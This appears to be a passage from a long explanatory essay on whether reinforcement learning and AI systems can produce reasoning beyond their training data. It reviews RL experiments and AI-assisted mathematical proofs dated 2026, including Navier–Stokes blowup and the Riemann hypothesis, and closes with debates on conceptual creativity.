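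In theory, RL is likely to stay within the base model's range. Most of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of attempts at the same problem, makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and makes the others less likely. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group. When each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight contain a success, and when the chance is zero, none do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no signal. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current RL mostly preserves the set of solutions a base model can reach instead of expanding it.

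The argument is valid for a true zero, but a language model gives every text a positive probability unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely options. In practice, "zero" usually means too rare to appear in a feasible number of attempts. A more important gap in the argument is that the model uses the same weights for every problem, so success on one problem changes its chances on others, including problems on which it has never earned a reward.

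Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with four invented systems of algebra. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each expression describes steps along a line. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so their sum is 30 steps back, or BACK(ec). The researchers used RL to train models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent had a success rate of at least one in eight after RL, and the average success rate for that group was 60 percent.

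This can happen because the success rates of individual steps multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 30 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24 percent of the time. Raising each step to 70 percent raises the chain's success rate to 0.7⁵ = 16.8 percent, about 70 times as high. Here RL has only improved skills the model already had, but the improvement looks like a new ability when measured on whole problems. Heninger's chess example involves the same change of level.

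Wang and colleagues go too far in calling a model that fails every attempt "fundamentally devoid" of the capability. A model that solves a problem in 0.24 percent of attempts would fail 128 times in a row 73 percent of the time, but given 1,024 attempts, it would solve the problem at least once 92 percent of the time. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

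### A grammar with every step on record

With ordinary language models, nobody can be sure that a strategy was missing from pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by generating all the training data from an artificial grammar. Each of its 20 letters can expand into certain strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. A contraction reverses one of these steps. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on random chains of single expansions and contractions with no goal.

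They then set it the task of contracting an expanded word, such as ndiq, back to the letter it came from. One solution contracts nd to q (giving qiq), then iq to s (giving qs), and finally qs to a. The model has to write out the word before and after every step, and it may use only 256 tokens. An ordinary solution fits within that limit at level 1, but is one step too long at level 2 and four steps too long at level 5. The model can solve the longer problems only by merging steps. It could contract nds directly to a, which combines two successive contractions, or ndiq directly to qs, which performs two independent ones at once. The pretraining data contained no merged steps of either kind.

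The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new problems and solved 14 of them. Ten of these were at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, it failed all 32,768 attempts. After RL on only levels 1 to 3, the model solved problems at both of those higher levels within 16 attempts.

The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could have earned it with contractions that the grammar doesn't allow. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. At first, the model mainly got better at ordinary contractions. Merged successive steps started becoming more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook ordinary ones at around 12,500, while merged independent steps became common later. By the end, most uses of merged successive steps repeated ones the model had found earlier, so it was drawing on a stock of shortcuts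 rather than finding new ones each time.

A comparison method, rejection fine-tuning, kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate them. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid, because an attempt can succeed despite containing a bad step, and imitation copies the whole attempt. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and in both failures. Imitation makes the shortcut more likely, because half of the examples it copies contain it. GRPO makes it less likely, because the shortcut is more common among the failures (100 percent) than among the successes (50 percent). In Sutton's terms, both methods had variation, but GRPO was better at evaluation and retention.

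The pretraining data also mattered. When contractions were rare in it, RL never reliably produced merged steps. Adding more contractions but scattering them, so that one seldom followed another, didn't help much. The model had to see contractions in sequence during pretraining before it could learn to merge steps.

This is the clearest evidence that RL can build procedures that nobody demonstrated. But these procedures are shorter ways to do what the base model could already do one step at a time, and with a longer limit the base model might have solved some of the hard problems without them. Each valid merged step is equivalent to a combination of the original rules, even though the step itself was never demonstrated. The shortcuts still aren't trivial, since mathematicians use lemmas in the same way. They also brought solutions within a fixed budget, which is part of Cao and Yang's test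 for a worthwhile new concept.

### From letters to circuits

Because the grammar's letters are arbitrary, the model might have memorised the rewarded strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, simplify logical circuits. One shortcut replaces A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) with A. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so B ⊕ B is always false and doesn't affect A. The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens and changed the variable names in every problem. Before RL, they taught the model to remove one operation at a time, without showing it the shortcuts they later studied.

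At the four levels where an ordinary solution didn't fit, the model rarely succeeded before RL, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps.

The shortcuts carried over to new cases, but only to similar ones. RL had required two patterns, and the model applied them correctly in all 42 circuits where they came up. In seven of nine circuits, it also applied a related pattern that its training had never demonstrated or required, replacing X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) with X (∨ means "or"). But it never used the absorption law, which replaces (X ∧ Y) ∨ X with X (∧ means "and"), though this would have helped in 11 circuits. The first three patterns all remove a part whose value is constant, so RL had generalised that idea but had not led the model to absorption,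 which works differently. Qwen3 had surely read about Boolean algebra during pretraining, and the meaningless tokens make that knowledge harder to use but don't remove it. The circuits are therefore weaker evidence than the grammar that a shortcut is new, though they are better evidence that it is general.

### Combining skills the model already has

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model has to know before RL can combine its skills. They invented biographies and asked questions that required one fact from the model's memory and another from the prompt. For example, the prompt might name the new chief editor of a magazine, and the model would have to remember who the editor's business partner is and what that partner does.

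A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained directly on examples of such questions, answered 90 percent correctly when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18 percent when the chain included a relation that had never appeared in its training questions. Another model learned the two skills, recalling facts and reading them from a prompt, separately. It did poorly on combined questions at first, but RL on 12,800 of them nearly doubled its accuracy. Models with only one of the two skills gained much less from the same RL.

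The pass@k curves also differed. For the model trained directly on combined questions, the version without RL matched the RL version by k = 32, so RL had only made its existing answers more reliable. For the model trained on separate skills, a clear gap remained at k = 512. Before RL, 86 percent of this second model's errors involved facts in the prompt, usually early in the chain. Afterwards, 70 percent involved facts from memory, usually near the end. The model had evidently learned to connect the two sources and was now limited by which facts it could recall. Imitation alone had done badly on similar questions in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues.

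RL has also raised success at every tested k in a more practical setting. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks trained an agent to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. After three rounds of RL on biomedical reports, the agent's best score from two attempts was higher than the original model's best from 16. On another task, the developers left out of RL the training questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. After RL, 37.2 percent of those questions became at least partly solvable.

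This shows again that a model can improve on problems that never gave it a reward, but it isn't good evidence of new abilities. If the original model could solve a question in 1 percent of attempts, it would have an 85 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row. Even without more training, it would solve some of the "unsolved" questions if it tried them again. The developers would need hundreds of attempts per question to show that the original model couldn't catch up.

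### When most of the gain is presentation

Some of what RL adds has little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 13 points during RL on mathematics problems. They tracked its features during training by applying the same sparse autoencoder at each point, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. The features that grew most were related to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, mathematical formatting and the start of new steps.

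The researchers then strengthened these features in the base model without training it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5 percent to 19 percent, about the same as after RL (17.5 percent). They estimate that, overall, this kind of intervention recovers around 80 percent of RL's gain. But the base model had often found the right answer and failed to mark it in the way the grader expected. Ignoring format, it was already right 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for the RL model.

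A separate test used 29 grade-school problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token but got right after RL. With sampling instead, the base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate per attempt was 23.5 percent. On problems this easy, RL had little room to add solutions the base model couldn't already reach. Showing the base model a few worked examples in the prompt recovered 97 percent of RL's gain on grade-school problems but only 36 percent on a harder set, so RL appears to contribute more as problems get harder.

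In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harder problems, a set of 120 from the AIME. RL raised a model's accuracy on them from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Only making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, recovered 35 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places made its results much worse, so the benefit depends on choosing the right word at the right moment. In a sample of successful solutions, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary rewording.

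These results also qualify the earlier finding that sharpening a base model's probabilities for complete answers can match RL. Sharpening recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain for three models on an easier set of problems, but brought no consistent improvement on the AIME problems.

At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems, the RL model 61.4 percent, and the combination of the two 67.5 percent. The combination probably did better because it kept more of the base model's variety. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, the combination in 9.7 and the RL model in 3.2. RL had made the model better at selecting what to write but reduced the variation from which a discovery has to come. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the combination reached solutions unavailable to the base model, and its lead over the base model might be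 due to chance.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results look contradictory mainly because the experiments begin from very different places.

| Study | Task | Attempts by the model before RL | Did it catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 29 grade-school problems | 64 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 120 competition problems | 256 | Yes |
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics benchmarks | up to 1,024 | Yes |
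| Cheng and colleagues, trained on combined questions | Invented biographies | 32 | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, trained on separate skills | Invented biographies | 512 | No |
| *KARL* | Biomedical reports | 16 | No |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Grammar, levels 4 and 5 | 1,024 | No |

How much of a complete solution the model had already learned seems to explain the pattern, while the number of attempts does not. Ordinary pretraining text contains many worked mathematics problems, so a base model may already combine the necessary steps now and then, and RL makes it do so more often. According to *The Invisible Leash*, some researchers think base models catch up only in areas like this, where they were already well trained. In the grammar and in the biographies with separate skills, the model had learned the parts but not how to combine them, so RL could still build the combinations. When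 a part was missing too, RL achieved little.

A model's room for improvement also matters. Du and colleagues found that, when they ignored formatting, RL did little to improve correctness in models already tuned for mathematics, while a base model gained 10 to 15 percentage points.

Conclusions about a single model could also depend on how long it is trained. If Abdulsalam and colleagues had stopped after 5,000 rounds, they would have seen a model that was better at the steps it already knew, and might have concluded that RL adds nothing new. Du and colleagues found that 86 percent of the growth in the features they tracked occurred in the first 50 steps of training and mostly concerned format. Over 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30 to 41 percent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) similarly treats the narrowing and widening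 of a model's range as two stages that can occur in the same training run.

None of these language models built a strategy from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did. Part of the reason is that Go provides a steady training signal. One of two random players has to win, so even the worst play earns some reward, and the program's opponent improves along with it. A language model attempting a hard proof has no such signal, so it has to find its first success using what it learned from people or from easier problems.

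## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

No training set can demonstrate how to solve a problem that nobody has solved. Open problems in mathematics therefore test the closure claim more directly than games or benchmarks do, and a proof checker can confirm the answers. Until recently, language models had solved hardly any open problems that mathematicians cared about. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

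### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, treating a fluid as continuous instead of following its molecules. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent singularities by smoothing out the motion.

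On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, which proves that singularities can form. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a fluid that starts at rest, keeps its energy below a fixed limit and still reaches unlimited speed in finite time. An outside force sets the fluid moving, which the official problem allows as long as the force is smooth. Without that condition the problem would be easy, because you could choose a motion that reaches infinite speed and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. That force would usually become infinite too, so the breakdown would come from the force rather than from the fluid's own behaviour.

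A simpler equation has the same difficulty. Suppose a speed x obeys x′ = x² − x + f, where x′ is its rate of change, x² makes fast motion faster, −x is friction and f is the outside force. The function x = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at time t = 1. Its rate of change is exactly x², so the force must equal x to cancel the friction, and it becomes infinite too. Adding ½ gives x = 1/(1 − t) + ½, which becomes infinite at the same time but requires a constant force of ¼, because the terms that become infinite cancel.

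OpenAI's solution involves a vortex that spirals inwards as it stretches out. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity become very large but balance so precisely at every point of the vortex that only a smooth force remains. The proof first builds an approximate flow, then corrects it to every order, then uses fast oscillations to deal with the remaining stress. The last step resembles convex integration, which mathematicians had already applied to fluids for more than a decade.

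The idea of using an outside force to reach a singularity also came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most of their colleagues simulated a promising flow on a computer, then proved that the numerical errors were too small to matter. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers and combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution by itself, into a solution with a singularity. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

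Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's forces were too rough for the Clay problem. Each layer required only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth functions can be rough. For example, every term of sin(x) + sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + … is a smooth wave, yet the sum has no slope anywhere. The missing step was a construction that kept the total force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

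OpenAI's staff directed the search. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that ask for a proof of smoothness and other groups the versions that ask for a proof of breakdown. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had the proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

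The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

The agents wrote far too little text to have found the proof by blind search. The proof runs to about 120 pages, or very roughly 120,000 tokens, and the agents wrote about a million tokens for each one in the proof. In Achille and Soatto's terms, a million complete attempts make up for only 20 missing bits. Agents that can verify useful steps along the way can make up for another 20 after each step, but choosing 120,000 tokens blindly from a vocabulary of 100,000 involves about two million bits. Nearly all the guidance must therefore have come from what the model had learned, what it could look up and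 what its supervisors told it.

### Who already had the method?

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced singularities for the Euler equations and two related systems, all with smooth forces. They built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a Lean-verified Euler proof by 22 August. OpenAI says its own effort began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

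The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Quanta Magazine takes Buckmaster's statement to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

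Whether drafts of the Euler work entered the training data also affects what the result shows about closure. If they did, the model would have seen a demonstration of how to make the force smooth, and its achievement would have been to adapt that method to fluids with viscosity. This would be contamination even though no published text contained the answer.

A rumour conveys much less, but it still has some value. Someone who learns that a problem has been solved knows that a solution is within reach, and can concentrate on that problem instead of spreading their effort over six. OpenAI says the rumours, along with its new model's performance, prompted it to try the Millennium problems.

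The use of an outside force is only weak evidence of a leak, because a force is allowed in the official versions of the problem where the goal is to prove a breakdown. The agents could also have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in a stored copy of the internet that they could read. And OpenAI's agents solved a different version of the Euler problem from the one Alpöge and Buckmaster solved using a force. However, few people were pursuing the forced approach, and only OpenAI can examine what its model trained on.

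Under any of these accounts, the finished Navier–Stokes proof was new, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had only an unverified proof for an easier version of the equations. How large a step the system took remains uncertain. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, on the blog What's new, that experts now widely expected singularities to be possible with a smooth force, and even without one. *Finite-time blowup*, a post by another mathematician on the blog Quomodocumque, reports that Tao thought the method Alpöge and Buckmaster had used was in principle not so far from Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's step looks smaller compared with this work than with the 90-year history of the problem. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster went further, with a singularity in Navier–Stokes that needs no outside force.

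### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt

On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Doubts about private drafts are weaker here, because it is hard to believe that people had secretly made progress on so many. The mathematician Peter Woit nevertheless raises the possibility in *Slopocalypse*, where he also complains that the release was disorganised and that some of the proofs were wrong.

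According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. It classed 63 percent of these as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Within days, it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They report that 42 percent have a complete Lean proof, while *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts 127 problems, or 34 percent.

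People gave the model little direction beyond choosing the problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most solutions came from a single prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

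This is better evidence of learned guidance than the Navier–Stokes proof. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. If such a paper has 100,000 tokens, the model wrote only 10 to 200 times that many, so it was following promising lines of argument from early on. These figures leave out the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which may have taught the model which lines are promising.

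The model solved fewer than one in ten of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI hasn't said which ones it failed to solve. If models can only recombine known techniques, the model should have failed more often on problems where the literature offered little help. Researchers could check this if they had the full list, for example by asking specialists to rate how far each problem is from existing methods without telling them which ones the model had solved.

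In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that mathematicians tend to have a few tricks that they use again and again. One of Sauer's is to replace a manifold, which is a curved space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on the curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in another paper. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which Sauer says could hardly be farther apart. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative".

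At the level of techniques, this looks like composition, since the model took a known tool and found new uses for it. Finding those uses is still a considerable achievement. A thousand tricks form about half a million pairs, and no mathematician knows more than a small fraction of the tricks well enough to notice which pairs would work together. A model that has learned from everyone's papers has a large advantage, as models did in the experiments on pooling different experts' knowledge.

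Some of the work may go beyond this. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the papers contain clever new ideas, and he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do many new things with them. How mathematicians use these ideas will be a better measure of originality than first impressions, which come from people who have had only days to read hundreds of papers.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

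One of the October results was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ arithmetic operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large table can be split into four blocks, and each block into four smaller ones, and so on, so the saving repeats at every level and the exponent falls from 3 to about 2.81. Researchers reduced it further over the next half-century.

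| Method | Exponent | Extra work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers had expected to reach | 2 | 4 times |

In November, OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, or 9/4. A single method is enough to show that an exponent is achievable. Proving that no better exponent exists requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, which can't be done by trying out algorithms and timing them.

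An intermediate step in the model's proof gives another result that mathematicians had sought for decades. It concerns how many gates, or simple logical components, a circuit needs to check whether a list contains any item twice as the list grows. For general circuits and problems of this kind, researchers had only proved lower bounds proportional to the length of the list. According to Fakti.bg's *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика*, a Bulgarian news report, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the proof gives a higher bound, of at least n(log n)^a gates for a list of n items and some positive constant a. The Lean check of the exponent doesn't fully cover this bound.

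OpenAI had not presented the bound as a discovery, and Zamir says it's unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed its importance before publication. This partly supports Richard Sutton's argument that generating something new is different from recognising its value. The system clearly evaluated the bound as a step, since it used the bound to prove something else. But if neither the model nor the team saw that the bound mattered in its own right, readers could easily have missed it in a long and difficult text if two specialists hadn't known what their field was looking for.

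### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a formula from the nineteenth century predicts about 78,627. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 for a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers and can be drawn as points on a plane. According to the hypothesis, every point within a certain vertical strip where the function equals zero lies on the line down the middle of the strip. Any such point to the right of that line would make the prime numbers less regular.

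The first AI result came in August, when Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude, drawing on decades of earlier research, had raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. The second, in the October release, was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that a band of fixed width along the right edge of the strip contains no zeros. Mathematicians had previously known only of an empty region that gets thinner the higher you go. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted by thezvi, wrote that a person would have received an instant Fields Medal for this.

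On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalised version. The proof starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for the related problem of counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. The method constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at each solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions, because the polynomial can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats.

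The difficulty is finding something like a repeated zero among the whole numbers. Derivatives detect repeated zeros in polynomials, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number usefully. According to Alpöge's note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an existing tool that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, and each lift serves as one repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for primes up to X, so about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians.

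Human direction mattered a lot at the start. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and led Claude to a similar situation in number theory. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and warned that his summary of them might make no sense. So he can't have demonstrated those parts, and nobody else seems to have known them.

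Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a proof without AI and had shown others a draft of about 900 pages months before. This raises the question of provenance again, but less seriously than the Euler work did, because thezvi describes Masullo's approach as distinct and the draft still had gaps. However, the proof by Alpöge and Claude does have a recent outside source, since its timeline begins with a determinant related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced in its October release. One company's AI therefore seems to have given another's a starting point within weeks, and the ideas available to these systems no longer come only from people.

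### Is there a new idea in the proof?

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, members of the Lean community had confirmed, without needing to understand the argument, that the code was valid and proved the actual Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard, who took part in the check, says mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

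In the same article, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said the quasi-Riemann proof contained many familiar ideas, which people had played with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. But at first glance, the full proof seemed to him to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

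Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof's code has since shrunk to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in an aggressively shortened version, and that leading mathematicians are starting to follow the argument. The shortest version is less than half a percent of the original's length, so most of the first proof evidently had nothing to do with its central ideas.

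In March, before the proof appeared, Tao had said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure it would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If that was right, the proof must contain one or the other. This matters for the closure debate because a new connection between known areas is still a recombination, whereas a new type of mathematics might not be. Alpöge describes a proof that uses theta lifts and descends from Stepanov's argument, which sounds more like a new connection. But he also calls one of his two starting ideas "new and shocking", so the proof may contain both.

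Tao may also have been wrong about what the problem needed. He had suggested 35 days before the announcement that a proof would take something beyond current AI and might come around 2050. A result can surprise experts this much because the system went further beyond existing mathematics than they thought it could, or because existing mathematics reached further than they knew. Their surprise is equally consistent with both explanations, so to tell which is right, mathematicians will have to check whether the shortened proof depends on any object or principle that they can't easily describe in existing terms.

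### Beyond the famous proofs

A broad list of open problems gives a better idea of how far the successes extend than a few famous proofs, which could be lucky exceptions or results that a company chose to publicise. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months, and that this is unprecedented in the history of science.

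Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up only 21 percent of the results in the October release. This share matters because a single counterexample refutes a general statement, and a computer can test a great many candidates. If AI systems were solving problems mainly this way, their success would be evidence of speed more than of reasoning. Some counterexamples also require more than a quick search. The Navier–Stokes singularity is a counterexample to the idea that smooth flows stay smooth, and it takes more than 100 pages to construct.

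Lists of top problems are biased toward those with a large literature, including many partial results and failed approaches that a model can learn from. Solving them is therefore strong evidence that models can finish what people have worked on for a long time, but weaker evidence about what models can do where there is little earlier work. Credit is also hard to divide between people and AI, because some of the solutions djbinder has in mind came from mathematicians who used AI heavily, as Alpöge did.

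### What remains of the closure claim

A system trained on human data can produce solutions that people have not already found. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both reach results that nobody had proved, and computer checks confirm them. Private drafts might make some steps less novel, but they can't account for hundreds of solutions across most areas of mathematics.

The composition reading is harder to refute with a proof, because every valid proof, by a human or a model, combines existing axioms and rules. If the reading is applied to techniques instead, Sauer's trick fits it well, but the Riemann proof may not. A verified proof also doesn't show that the system has formed a new concept. Showing that requires a separate definition of what counts as one, and different evidence.

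These results also can't show that imitation alone would have been enough, because the systems that produced them relied on much more than pretraining. Reinforcement learning can build procedures that nobody demonstrated, agents can test ideas by running programs, and Lean can reject bad arguments. In two of the cases, people also chose an easier problem to start from. Researchers could begin to separate these contributions by giving the same 4,000 problems to a base model and its fully trained version, with the same tools and number of tokens. Even a handful of long proofs from the base model would suggest that much of the guidance came from human text. If only the fully trained version found such proofs, later training would be the likely explanation, though the base model might have failed because it had never learned to work as an agent.

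Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a model can reach the answer without observing anything. Understanding AI points out that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This failure is only weak evidence of a limit, since the Navier–Stokes proof took more than 300 times as many tokens. But physics also needs experiments to decide between equally consistent theories.

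## Can a model form a new concept, or only combine known ones?

The proofs of 2026 do not refute one version of the closure claim. Its defenders accept that models can solve problems nobody has solved, but argue that they do so only with concepts people already had. They usually take their examples from physics, especially from Einstein, who changed what physicists meant by time and gravity.

### Three kinds of creativity

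Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguishes three forms of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new things inside a conceptual space, the rules and constraints that determine what makes sense in some field. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of exploration, and relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as examples of transformation. In the deepest cases, according to the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), people have thoughts that their earlier conceptual spaces made impossible.

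Boden holds that AI can model all three forms. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes one way to attempt the third, transformation. A model separates a problem's fixed requirements from the assumptions that could change, proposes different assumptions, and solves the problem under those. Transformation then becomes a search through sets of rules instead of solutions, much as Heninger's new chess strategies were sequences of ordinary moves.

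*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) objects that the new rules would still come from a probabilistic model of human language, and so couldn't depart far enough from what already exists. But this assumes that such a model can't depart that far, which is the point in dispute. A model of human language also assigns probabilities to sentences nobody has written, and some of those sentences state new rules.

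### Relativity from the physics of 1915

The computer scientist Vishal Misra holds that models can't form new concepts. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) imagines training a model on physics from before 1915 and giving it unlimited computing power. He predicts that the model could refine Newton's theory and connect known results but would never derive relativity, because it "cannot reject absolute time and propose spacetime".

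In The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), Misra concludes that language models perform Bayesian inference, which means updating the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. He bases this on experiments in which small networks estimated probabilities in tasks that were too large to memorise but had exact answers the researchers could calculate. Transformers matched those answers to within about a thousandth of a bit. On this view, evidence only moves a model among the concepts it already has, while Einstein created new ones. The interviewer, Martin Casado, adds that nearly all the physics text of the time supported Newton, so a model would treat contrary observations as anomalies, and Misra agrees.

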